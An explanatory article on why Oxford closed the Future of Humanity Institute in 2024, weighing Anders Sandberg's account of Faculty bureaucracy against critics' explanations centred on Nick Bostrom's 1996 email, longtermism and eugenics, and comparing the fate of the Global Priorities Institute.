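# Critics' explanations of the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

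## How did FHI close, and what does Sandberg's Final Report say was the cause?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring, contracts and accounts, although many of its researchers came from other disciplines, such as computer science, mathematics and economics. They studied the long-run future of humanity, especially existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, became a bestseller and made FHI widely known.

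FHI also had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism, both of which reach well beyond Oxford. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, joined FHI early and stayed to the end. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Bostrom laid some of the groundwork for it in a 2003 paper, and Ord introduced it to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020).

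Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. The fullest account from inside comes from Anders Sandberg, who worked there from January 2006 until it closed. In the institute's Final Report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), he mostly blames the Faculty's bureaucracy. Critics have pointed instead to a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, the institute's ideas, or its management.

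### From three researchers to forty, and back

FHI started as a three-year project with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and philanthropist. In the early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". After *Superintelligence* came out, money was no longer the problem. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, granted FHI £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The first round of funding from Martin's school at Oxford had been £1.3m, spread over 2006 to 2012. The donation behind the 2018 grant was at the time the largest in the Faculty's history.

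FHI hired more people after its funding increased. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, the study of how institutions should steer the development and use of AI, and it became FHI's largest team. From 2018, a Research Scholars Programme took in young researchers for two years at a time. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, and Sandberg describes desks crammed into every conceivable space.

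In 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from raising money and hiring (the freeze). The journalist Tom Ough, whose history *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* draws on interviews with former staff, dates the hiring ban to late 2020 and adds that it was occasionally relaxed after negotiation. Ough attributes the ban to the university, while Sandberg attributes it to the Faculty, and neither cites a document that would settle who imposed it.

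In 2021 the AI governance team left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2022 FHI lost the ability to update its own website, and by June of that year, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. Senior staff discussed hiring a chief executive to run FHI while Bostrom directed the research, moving to one of Oxford's colleges or to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university altogether. None of this happened. Staff were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford, and they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, though Ough gives no evidence that it did.

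In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted him to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

Any explanation therefore has to account for two decisions, the freeze that shrank FHI and the non-renewal that closed it about three years later. The two may not share a cause. The 1996 email, for instance, became public in January 2023, too late to have prompted the freeze but early enough to have influenced the non-renewal.

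### Sandberg's case against the Faculty

Sandberg describes FHI's final years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He argues that FHI worked fast and changed direction when a more important question turned up, while the Faculty had rigid rules and decided slowly. In his account, this mismatch kept FHI from using money it had already raised and from hiring people it wanted. Because of the freeze, FHI then lost its lead researchers and most of its promising junior ones, and by 2023 not much of the institute remained.

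The best-known piece of evidence is a joke unit of measurement that one of FHI's administrators invented. One "Oxford" is the work of reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that is how many it really took to get one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The figure will be believable to anyone who has worked in a large university, but Sandberg does not name or date the grant, or say how many of the emails came from each side. The count explains very well why FHI's staff were exasperated, but does much less to explain why the Faculty would forbid them to hire. It could even be used to argue the Faculty's side, since somebody there presumably had to deal with a good share of the emails too.

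The £13.3m grant is better evidence, because the funder, the sum and the year are all on record. Sandberg writes that a large part of it remained unspent because the Faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and then imposed hiring freezes. He gives no figure for the unspent part, but the grant still rules out the simple explanation that FHI ran out of money. The limited administrative capacity may partly explain why the Faculty turned away staff whom an outside donor had offered to pay for. A small office that could not keep up with the appointments already in the queue would have had reason to stop taking new ones and to discourage new grants. Sandberg does not draw this inference, and no document confirms it, but it follows naturally from his account of the money.

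Sandberg makes two complaints about hiring. He says that appointments of senior researchers whose home discipline belonged to another faculty were "nearly impossible to arrange". He also objects to the demand for a conventional academic background, meaning postdoctoral posts at elite universities. He writes that this demand worked against minorities and in some instances practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. He names no candidates and describes no specific cases, so an outsider cannot check either complaint. The barrier cannot have been absolute, because Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011, and Ough found that non-philosophers came to outnumber philosophers by a wide margin. The complaint is most plausible if it concerns senior posts and the time and effort that each unusual appointment took.

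Sandberg also cites the departure of the AI governance team. He writes that the team left to escape "bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration", and he points to its success as an independent organisation. If he is right about the motive, FHI's largest group considered the Faculty's rules worse than losing the Oxford name. But he quotes nobody from the team, and it left after the hiring freeze had begun. Its departure may show only how a hiring freeze affects a group that wants to grow, which makes it weak evidence about FHI's relationship with the Faculty before the freeze.

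Bostrom contributes a passage to the Final Report praising FHI's administrators. He recalls Tanya Singh working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks on end, and a Yale Law School graduate who volunteered for the lowliest office tasks. These details show how much labour it took to keep FHI running inside Oxford. Bostrom also contrasts "the caliber of our people" with that of "the typical university administrators", who would probably have found the comparison insulting.

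A more general problem with blaming bureaucracy is that the Faculty's rules did not apply to FHI alone. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, another young research centre in the same Faculty with close links to effective altruism, outlasted FHI; he calls it less zany and more academically legible. Sandberg's evidence shows that the Faculty was slow and that its slowness did real damage. But explaining why FHI in particular had to stop hiring requires something that set it apart, such as its size, way of working, subject matter or conduct towards the Faculty. The Final Report itself contains some material for such an explanation.

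### The faults he admits

Under the heading "Where we failed", Sandberg concedes that FHI neglected its host. He writes that an organisation inside a larger one has to work at the relationship, and that "we did not invest enough in university politics and sociality". He also admits that FHI made "serious missteps" several times in dealing with other parts of the university, because its people misjudged how others would receive a message. He does not say what the messages were, who sent them, or when. Those details matter because a misstep in 2019 or 2020 could be the missing cause of the freeze.

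Sandberg's remaining admission is that FHI stayed informal for too long as it grew. It began as a handful of people who could settle things in conversation. Replacing that informality without creating either paralysis or a failure to delegate is tricky, he writes, and "in my opinion we somewhat failed". Bostrom was FHI's director for its whole existence, but Sandberg's admissions are collective and he never says which of the failures were Bostrom's, though some former staff have been blunter.

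These concessions are in tension with the advice that follows for anyone who wants to start another FHI. Sandberg lists the institute's habit of giving little weight to structure, process, plans and hierarchy among the things that made it what it was. He says it also played down organisational politics, credentials and mainstream acceptance. He warns that the lack of structure sometimes backfired and that a successor should not ignore institutional politics. Even so, the habits he recommends closely resemble the failures he regrets. He seems to think that FHI's originality and its trouble with Oxford had some of the same causes, though he never says so outright.

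The list also includes short contracts. FHI hired people for two or three years at a time because, Sandberg explains, it is "basically impossible" to fire anyone at the university. This let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. He estimates that FHI offered extensions to perhaps 30% of its hires. He regards this as a strength and adds that it filtered out careerists.

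It also made FHI vulnerable to a hiring freeze, because an institute that replaces most of its staff every few years has to keep hiring. Suppose that all 40 people had been on first contracts of at most three years, and that 30% of them had stayed on. With no new appointments, about 12 would have remained after three years, even if nobody had been dismissed. The real numbers were messier, since several senior researchers stayed for a decade or more and the Faculty sometimes relaxed the ban. But the example shows how a freeze could do so much damage by itself, and why the Faculty did not have to fire anyone in 2023 and could let the contracts run out.

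Sandberg was somewhat more even-handed in a personal post that he published alongside the Final Report. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant part. He compares Oxford to a coral reef where colourful fish can hide in crannies, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". It could then either remain exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours. He adds that a growing organisation has to adjust its relations with its surroundings as well as its internal workings. This explanation still involves a clash of cultures, but it attributes much of the problem to growth, which FHI chose.

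### What the Final Report leaves out

The Final Report runs to 92 pages, two of which cover the institute's final years. In that section, Sandberg spends one sentence on the freeze and two on the departures that followed. He mentions the freeze again when he explains the unspent grant. He gives the non-renewal one sentence. He reproduces no letter, minute or email from the Faculty, names no official who took either decision, and reports no reason that anyone at Oxford gave for the freeze. "Suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" may be right, but it is Sandberg's interpretation, not a finding from the Faculty's records.

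Sandberg also does not mention the 1996 email, the apology Bostrom published in January 2023, or Bostrom's suspension during Oxford's investigation anywhere in the Final Report. He knew about the apology, because according to Ough he posted it on Twitter on Bostrom's behalf. He may have thought the affair irrelevant, or out of place in a farewell. Because he does not discuss whether the affair contributed to the non-renewal, the Final Report is not evidence that it played no part.

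In the preamble, Sandberg calls the report an oral history by some of FHI's members, warns that it will be neither unbiased nor complete, and says that colleagues would emphasize different things. Oxford's research archive lists it as Future of Humanity Institute (2024), with a deposit date of 12 April, four days before the closure.

The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website adds little to the Final Report. It attributes the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy" and gives the same sequence of freeze, non-renewal and closure, partly in the same words. The sentence recording the start of the freeze is identical in both. The two documents are therefore better treated as a single account by FHI's own people than as independent confirmation of each other.

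*The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (Daily Nous, 2024) noted that the Faculty's reasons for the freeze "have not been made public". It could not tell whether they concerned personnel, administration, funding priorities or dissatisfaction with the research, and it asked readers not to speculate in the comments. In a three-sentence statement to Daily Nous, the university said it had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, thanked the research team for an important contribution, and said researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue to work on "this emerging field". The statement does not mention the freeze or the non-renewal, and it gives no reason for the closure. Its compliments are slight evidence against the idea that Oxford thought the whole subject worthless, though universities are usually polite in such statements.

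Ough later sent the university detailed questions. The university replied with another short statement, in which it said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment.

The only reason anyone attributes to Oxford comes from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. This fits Sandberg's remark about the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring, and it would be a good reason to stop an institute of 40 people from growing. It is more puzzling as a reason for the non-renewal, because FHI was much smaller by late 2023. Part of the explanation may be that FHI had by then lost much of its own administration. When Singh left in June 2022, the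 Faculty had to lend the institute a part-time administrator, who covered only a fraction of her hours.

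## What did David Thorstad argue about the Bostrom email, and does it explain the closure?

By late 2023, a controversy over a racist email had added to the tension between FHI and the Faculty over Oxford's shortage of administrators. Bostrom had written the email as a student and published it in January 2023, and the university opened an investigation. Within three days of its publication, the philosopher David Thorstad had criticised both the email and Bostrom's apology for it.

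Thorstad then belonged to the same Faculty as Bostrom. According to his CV, he was at the Global Priorities Institute from July 2020 to August 2023, when he became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University. He started his blog around the end of 2022 as *Ineffective Altruism*, and renamed it *Reflective Altruism* after readers found the first title harsher than he had intended. He does not consider himself an effective altruist, but in *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) lists much that he shares with the movement, including sympathy for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. He rejects longtermism and thinks that effective altruists exaggerate existential risk.

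### The email and the apology

In 1996, while he was a student in London, Bostrom wrote the email to the Extropians, an unmoderated mailing list about science fiction and future technology. The thread was about offensive ways of communicating. Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, printed most of the email in its January 2023 report *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*.

Bostrom wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking, and that a repugnant formulation appealed to him more if it was logically correct. His example was a sentence stating that Black people are "more stupid" than white people. He said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He meant that Black people probably have a lower average IQ than humanity in general, and that IQ is closely related to what people usually mean by "smart" and "stupid". He said he might have the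 facts wrong. He predicted that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he used a slur to show how it would sound to them. He concluded that such bluntness might be well received on the list, but that with other people it would be less effective and could cause "some personal damage".

Émile P. Torres, a critic of longtermism, came across the email and wrote about it in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. After hearing that somebody was searching the archive, Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023 to "get ahead of" what he feared would be a smear campaign.

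In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom completely repudiates the message and calls the slur repulsive. He adds that he had apologised on the list within 24 hours, and that the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now". He does not explain why, in that case, he said in the email that he thought the sentence was true. He writes that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare sometimes produces disparities in cognitive capacity, and he calls this a moral travesty. He says that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups is outside his expertise, and that he would leave the question to people who know more.

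In his apology, Bostrom also says he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", though he favours wide parental choice over genetic screening, including some uses that would count as enhancement. The email had not mentioned eugenics. An apology for a racist remark was an odd place to cite his own papers on human enhancement, and it gave his critics something else to criticise.

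### What Thorstad objected to

Thorstad published his first post on 12 January. That post and the two that followed became the start of a series called "Belonging", about who feels at home in effective altruism and who feels "marginalized, uncomfortable, or mistreated". He describes the first post as being about the email, the second about the community's reaction and the third about the prospects for reform.

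Many people who condemned Bostrom concentrated on the slur, but Thorstad also rejected the milder sentence about average IQ, which he addresses first. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, quotes Thorstad's post as calling such views "widely repudiated" and the product of "a long history of racist pseudoscience", and as saying that they "must be rejected".

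His complaint about the apology follows from this. If the idea of inherited racial differences in intelligence comes from pseudoscience, then leaving it to experts to debate treats a discredited idea as an open question. The forum critic understood Thorstad to be condemning Bostrom for not taking a side. Thorstad's later work suggests why neutrality would bother him. In 2024 he began a series on "human biodiversity", which he regards as the newest form of race science. One stated subject of the series is the harm people do by debating such ideas, as well as by promoting them.

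Thorstad's second post drew on the reaction among effective altruists. On 12 January the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in a one-paragraph statement. *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023) received a net score of 5 on the forum, while a reply by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, scored 177. Habryka accused the Centre of confidently making a false claim and of pretending to speak for a community it did not represent. The scores show that a plain condemnation was unpopular there, but not that readers approved of the email, since many of them disliked how the Centre had worded its statement.

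Other posts show how the argument affected some readers. Habiba Banu (2023), in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, wrote that she found debates about race and IQ "exceptionally emotionally tough" and did not plan to take part in any long ones in the comments. A series on belonging has to consider that the people a debate concerns most may stay out of it, even on a forum that is open to everyone in principle.

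Thorstad said he aimed to find "avenues for positive and lasting change" in and around effective altruism. The fourth post in his series is about a *TIME* magazine investigation into sexual harassment in the movement. The series discusses FHI because of its director, but Thorstad wanted to change a culture that extended well beyond one Oxford institute.

### Objections to his argument

The most damaging objection is that Thorstad attacked a claim Bostrom had not made. The email was about average IQ and did not mention genes. The forum critic complains that Thorstad immediately turned to genetics and ignored the environment. Average scores differ a great deal between people born in different decades (the Flynn effect), so a gap between two groups could have entirely environmental causes.

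An anonymous defender of Bostrom cited a report by an American Psychological Association task force as evidence in the discussion under *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive*, another forum post about the affair. The report was from 1996, the year of the email. It put the average IQ score of African Americans about 15 points below that of white Americans, though the difference might be shrinking. The task force found no support for a genetic explanation and wrote that "no one knows what causes this differential".

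If Thorstad meant to deny that a gap in scores existed, the task force contradicts him. If he meant to deny an innate gap, he was right about the state of the evidence, but he was answering a claim that is not in the email. The task force does not prove Bostrom right either, because it compared two groups of Americans, whereas he compared Black people with all of humanity, and he was the one who equated lower test scores with being "stupid".

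The same forum critic argues that it is wrong to condemn someone for saying they do not know or for not picking a side. This is a sound rule for scholars, but it fits the apology less well because Bostrom had picked a side in 1996, when he called his claim probable based on what he had read. To judge whether he still believed it, readers had only his repudiation of the email as a whole and his remark that he lacked expertise in genetics. He could have mentioned the task force's finding on genes without being an expert. Thorstad's complaint is fair as a criticism of an apology, since the people harmed deserve a clear answer, but much weaker as a general demand that philosophers take positions on psychology.

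The critic also objects to how Thorstad argued, because a claim can have a disgraceful history and still be true. The critic, who used to write against climate-change denial, compares the post to bad arguments that global warming is real, which focus on who funds the deniers. The critic says Thorstad offered no scientific evidence and linked to none. That may be unfair, because another forum user pointed readers to an appendix of the post for research discrediting race science.

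A different defence appeals to temperament. *Brief note*, written by someone with Asperger's, argues that effective altruism has been a refuge for people who are good at "decoupling", or judging a claim apart from its associations, and who often give offence without intending to. It argues that punishing them for this would drive away the kind of people who built the movement. The worry may be reasonable in general, but it does not fit this email, in which Bostrom accurately predicted how most people would take his sentence and explained why he liked the sentence anyway.

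Even some of Bostrom's sympathisers thought the apology fell short here. The anonymous defender opposed professional sanctions but wanted more evidence that Bostrom understood why the message was so upsetting. *Some brief, off-the-cuff sociological reflections on the Bostrom email* welcomes his refusal to bend his beliefs under social pressure, but calls it reasonable to say that he had not taken ownership of his earlier attitude or explained what had changed. Thorstad's point about the apology therefore does not depend on his view of the science.

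### Oxford's investigation

The Faculty's public position was close to Thorstad's. On 13 January its board published a statement about the views in "a faculty member's historic email and their recent apology", rejecting "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language" of the email. By mentioning the apology, the board implied that Bostrom had not put the matter right. In the statement, the board also affirmed academic freedom and said that the Faculty does not moderate its members' opinions, which would have made it awkward to punish him for an opinion alone.

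The chair of the board repeated the statement in an email to all philosophy students. She told them where to find support, and the Faculty planned to invite them to a meeting about racial equity. According to Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom*, she said she was "appalled and upset" by the 1996 email. Some students wanted the department to do more. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black philosophy student, told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students.

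By then the university and the Faculty were investigating. The Oxford Blue, another student newspaper, reported in *Investigation launched into Oxford don's racist email* that Bostrom had left the slur uncensored when he reproduced the email. The investigation ended on 10 August 2023, and Bostrom has since added a passage from the outcome to the page with his apology. In that passage, the university tells him that "we do not consider you to be a racist", says it considers the apology sincere, and commends him for having begun a process of reflection and self-education.

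Bostrom chose the passage, and it contains an ellipsis, so readers can't tell from it whether the investigators criticised him elsewhere or attached any conditions. But the wording is emphatic, and it is hard to imagine any context that could reverse its meaning.

### Whether any of this explains the closure

Thorstad has never said that the Bostrom email explains FHI's closure. He had published all three posts by May 2023, almost a year before FHI closed. Eight months after the closure, he reviewed every series on the blog and his plans for the next year in *Blog update* (Thorstad 2024), and listed no post on FHI's governance, management or end. He was pleased that "Belonging" had not grown in 2024, which he called "in many ways a calmer year than 2023". He probably would not have said this if he thought the email affair had ended in FHI's closure that year.

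Thorstad has since written about other subjects. His posts around the turn of 2026 were about how effective altruists reason and about AI forecasts, and in recent forum comments he has objected to the speakers at Manifest, a forecasting conference, up to and including the 2026 event. He criticised Bostrom's conduct and the culture around it, but he has not said what caused the closure.

Thorstad's criticism explains the closure only if people in the Faculty felt much as he did and acted on it when the contracts came up for renewal in late 2023. The board's statement makes it believable that they shared his view, but the only evidence that they acted on it is the timing, which is ambiguous. The non-renewal came a few months after the investigation, when the affair was still fresh, but the university had just told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist. Clearing a director and then closing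 the institute because of the same email would have been inconsistent, and hard on colleagues who had nothing to do with it. The Faculty could still have accepted the verdict and decided that FHI was no longer worth the trouble, but no public document shows that it did.

Thorstad's account of his journal rejections may be more useful for understanding how philosophers saw FHI's field. He says that when leading journals reject his papers criticising effective altruism, it is usually because editors or referees think the ideas he criticises are too poor to deserve a reply. One editor turned down his paper on theorems meant to show that AI systems would seek power, complaining of "computer scientists verging into bad philosophy of mind and futurism". Neither Thorstad nor the editor was talking about FHI or Oxford. Still, if many of the Faculty's philosophers thought the same way, FHI would have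 had few supporters there when it needed them, with or without the email. But contempt for the subject cannot fully explain the closure, since Thorstad's own institute outlasted FHI.

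## What do Émile Torres and other critics of longtermism say brought FHI down?

Unlike Thorstad, Émile P. Torres has said that the 1996 email helped end FHI. Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction, was a longtermist until about 2019 but now calls longtermism "a profoundly dangerous ideology". They knew Sandberg from conferences on existential risk, and in 2017 spent a month at a workshop on the subject in Sweden.

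Torres found the email in 2022, while preparing a series of articles for the magazine Truthdig on longtermism and eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Torres wrote to everyone in the thread, and one person confirmed that the email was genuine. Torres also asked Sandberg, who said it probably was and then, Torres believes, warned Bostrom. If so, Torres's enquiry prompted Bostrom's apology. Torres's article came out two weeks after the apology, on 23 January 2023.

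The Guardian article *‘Eugenics on steroids’* (Anthony, 2024), published twelve days after FHI closed, reports Torres's explanation of the closure. Torres understood the email to have been "the last straw for the Oxford philosophy department". The article's title is Torres's verdict on FHI's ideas. That verdict needs separate evidence, because the ideas could be as bad as Torres says and still have had nothing to do with the closure.

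The wording suggests that Torres heard about the last straw from someone else, or inferred it. Torres did not belong to the Faculty and does not seem to have published a fuller case for the claim since. Torres had also found the email, and so had some reason to believe that it mattered. But a last straw implies earlier problems, so Torres could accept everything Sandberg says about years of friction and add only the event that finally decided the matter.

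### The argument about eugenics

In arguing against the ideas, Torres worries less about Bostrom's email than about what he published afterwards. They write that the email was only a minor part of the article they first planned, and that "a single statement shouldn't define one's entire career".

In one of the founding papers on existential risk, published in 2002, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers to humanity. "Dysgenic", the opposite of "eugenic", describes a trend that spreads supposedly inferior genes. In the passage Torres quotes, Bostrom writes that intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated "in some places", which he does not name, and that over a long time people might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Torres sees a racial implication, because white people at the time tended to have fewer children than other groups.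 Torres also points out that twentieth-century eugenicists used the same worry about dysgenic pressures to justify immigration limits, bans on interracial marriage and forced sterilisation, which California alone inflicted on some 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979.

Bostrom returned to the subject in a 2017 book chapter with Sandberg, where they write that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies", citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. Torres found that one of these papers reports that Black people score about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower than white people on vocabulary tests. It also argues that earlier studies missed the negative correlation partly because they had left out non-white people. The paper therefore relies partly on race to reach the result Bostrom and Sandberg cite it for. Torres also found that Sandberg and the Oxford philosopher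 Julian Savulescu, in a chapter linking IQ to poverty and crime, had taken data from *The Bell Curve* (1994), a book notorious for its treatment of race and intelligence.

Torres also traces longtermism back to eugenics through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human nature. Bostrom has defended transhumanism for most of his career. The biologist Julian Huxley, one of its early champions, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Huxley wrote in 1950 that a humanity which believed in transhumanism would be "consciously fulfilling its real destiny". Torres compares this with *The Precipice*, in which Ord says that humanity should fulfil its long-term potential, and that doing so would probably mean becoming something beyond present-day humans. Torres expands on this history in a later Truthdig article, *Longtermism and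 Eugenics*. In another Truthdig article, *A Short History of Eugenics*, they start with Plato and credit Jean Gayon and Daniel Jacobi with the phrase "eternal return of eugenics".

### Replies to Torres

Torres quotes some of the evidence in Bostrom's defence. Bostrom calls racism unacceptable in a paper on transhumanist values, and an FAQ that he mostly wrote condemns the coercion in the old eugenics programmes and their "racialist and classist assumptions". Torres thinks the record contradicts these statements.

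Much of the disagreement is about coercion. A state that sterilises a woman against her will wrongs her whatever it hopes to achieve, and nothing comparable happens when parents choose between embryos. Philosophers call the voluntary kind "liberal eugenics", a term Torres considers misleading. Someone could grant that "eugenics" fits Bostrom's views on enhancement and still deny that those views deserve the horror people rightly feel about California's forced sterilisations. Torres answers that longtermism would in practice undermine liberty and make societies more uniform if powerful people in rich countries acted on it. This is a prediction about politics, and the passages on fertility do little to support it.

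The 2002 passage is also milder in context. Bostrom was listing everything that might ruin humanity's future, and such a list will include some unlikely items. Torres omits Bostrom's next points, that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution is too slow for the trend to matter before other developments overtake it. The 2017 citation is harder to excuse. Bostrom and Sandberg supported a claim about "modern societies" with research that was about thirty years old or more, and at least one of the sources they chose was bound to look bad next to the email. Still, citing a paper for one correlation does not mean endorsing the rest of it.

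Torres acknowledges that, after watching the rise of Nazism, Huxley came to think eugenicists should reject racism. Even if he had not, Ord's view of the future should be judged on its own merits. Torres's article also discusses at length the podcaster Sam Harris, the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Peter Singer, none of whom worked at FHI. Their views may help describe the circles in which longtermism spread, but they are poor evidence about FHI itself. A similar doubt applies to "TESCREAL", an acronym that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether the label is informative.

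People at FHI had reasons to defend it. When Avital Balwit, a researcher there, published a critique of Torres's earlier writing, Torres reproduced her whole text in *A Harmful Idea*, with rebuttals in between, and reminded readers that Bostrom was her boss. That was fair to mention, though it does not show that her critique was wrong.

A more useful witness is Sean_o_h, an Effective Altruism Forum user who worked closely with Bostrom at FHI from 2011 to 2015. His profile says he directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme at Cambridge, which identifies him as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He said publicly that he was unhappy with Bostrom's apology. But he says he never saw or heard racist views at FHI and would have left if he had, and he remembers Bostrom enthusiastically starting schemes to support scholars from regions such as South America. His testimony covers only four years and concerns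 Bostrom's behavior, so it doesn't address Torres's reading of the publications. It does count against the idea that the 1996 email shows what working at FHI was like.

### What other critics suggested

Anthony himself suggests that FHI's "cult-like following" may have alienated colleagues at Oxford. This hypothesis is at least about the people who made the decision. Philosophers who publish in journals that few people read may not enjoy sharing a Faculty with a bestselling author whom technology billionaires admire. But Anthony's speculation about how these colleagues felt cannot show that resentment influenced the freeze or the non-renewal.

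The Center for Genetics and Society, an American organisation that opposes human genetic enhancement and had criticised Bostrom since at least 2006, welcomed the closure in Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity*. The post calls effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies" and ends by describing FHI's demise as good news for the future of humanity. It guesses at one cause, saying it is not "much of a stretch" to think that the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and prominent supporter of effective altruism, affected the university's attitude. It gives no evidence from Oxford for this. It also says Oxford seems to be trying to "slide away" from its long association with Bostrom's kind of thinking, but this is an interpretation of an official statement that gives no reasons.

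Cherwell, the student newspaper, quoted Torres's verdict in its headline, *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. It mentioned both the email and Bankman-Fried's arrest but did not claim that either led to the closure. A reader who saw only the headline could assume that Oxford had acted on the accusation. Torres had been using the phrase since January 2023, when they applied it to longtermism in general.

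A less hostile critic commented in *harfe's Quick takes* (harfe, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum thread that reported the closure the day after it happened. This commenter sympathised with Oxford because FHI had blurred the line between scientific inquiry and activism. The example was a paper proposing a national institute for biological security in the UK, which the commenter agreed with but thought out of place in a university. Another user replied that social scientists make policy recommendations all the time, many of them far more controversial, and that some of FHI's other topics were more likely to have put academics off. The reply is convincing about the paper, since a proposal for better biosecurity during a pandemic is unlikely to have embarrassed a university.

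### Testing the explanations by date

Even Torres did not find the email until 2022, so it cannot have caused a freeze that began in 2020 unless someone in the Faculty had already seen it in the archives of a 1990s mailing list. It also cannot explain why FHI had already lost most of its staff by the time the remaining contracts came up for renewal. Bankman-Fried's disgrace also came too late to cause the freeze, since his company collapsed in November 2022.

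Either scandal could have contributed to the non-renewal in late 2023. In the thread that harfe started, a user asked how likely it was that Bostrom's controversies were partly to blame for the closure. Sean_o_h answered that he couldn't imagine they had helped FHI win allies in Oxford, but that its relationship with the Faculty and the university was "already highly dysfunctional". He knew this because he had been consulted, before the controversies, for a review of FHI's position within Oxford and its options.

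This is the most informative remark anyone has made about the timing, and it comes from someone outside Oxford with no obvious interest in protecting Bostrom from the consequences of the email. It also shows that people in the university were discussing FHI's future before the email became public, so the idea of changing or ending the arrangement did not depend on the scandal. Ó hÉigeartaigh does not say when the review took place, who commissioned it or what it recommended, and he admits elsewhere that he knows little about FHI's later relations with the university. His comment is compatible with Torres's claim, because a scandal might be enough to close an institute with hardly any allies left. But it makes the email less necessary as an explanation, since by 2023 the Faculty had kept FHI from hiring freely for about three years and might well have let the last contracts expire anyway.

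FHI's ideas, by contrast, were public long before the freeze, so a critic who blames them has to explain what changed by 2020. Bostrom published the passage on dysgenic pressures three years before he founded FHI at Oxford, and the chapter with Sandberg came out a year before Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, at the time the largest donation in the Faculty's history. The Faculty tolerated the ideas for fifteen years and accepted a great deal of money in that time. Anthony's suggestion explains the timing somewhat better, since FHI became more famous after *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and resentment can build up slowly. But FHI's growth in staff fits the same period equally well, and it would have caused the Faculty more work.

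### The Global Priorities Institute

If longtermism itself was the problem, the Global Priorities Institute, the Faculty's other institute with close links to longtermism, should have been in trouble too. It opened in 2018 and studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics. Its publications include "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism. It also counts MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as a book by one of its staff. Torres attacks that book in the article on eugenics because MacAskill discusses cloning or genetically engineering people with exceptional research ability to keep technology advancing. Torres's criticism therefore applies to the Global Priorities Institute as well. The institute was also more exposed to the Bankman-Fried scandal than FHI was, because MacAskill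 was a friend of Bankman-Fried, according to Cherwell.

Yet the Faculty treated FHI and the Global Priorities Institute differently. Sometime after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 to the Global Priorities Institute, through Oxford and the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university. Oxford was therefore still willing to accept money for this kind of research from FHI's largest funder, years after the Faculty had stopped FHI from raising any.

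The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also closed, at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after FHI. Its website gives no reason, and Oxford does not appear to have given one publicly. Without knowing the reason, it would be rash to use GPI's closure to explain FHI's. The two closures could mean that the university wanted to be rid of longtermism, but research centres also close when their grants run out or their senior people leave. GPI was the institute most openly devoted to longtermism, and it kept working in the same Faculty for about five years after the freeze on FHI began.

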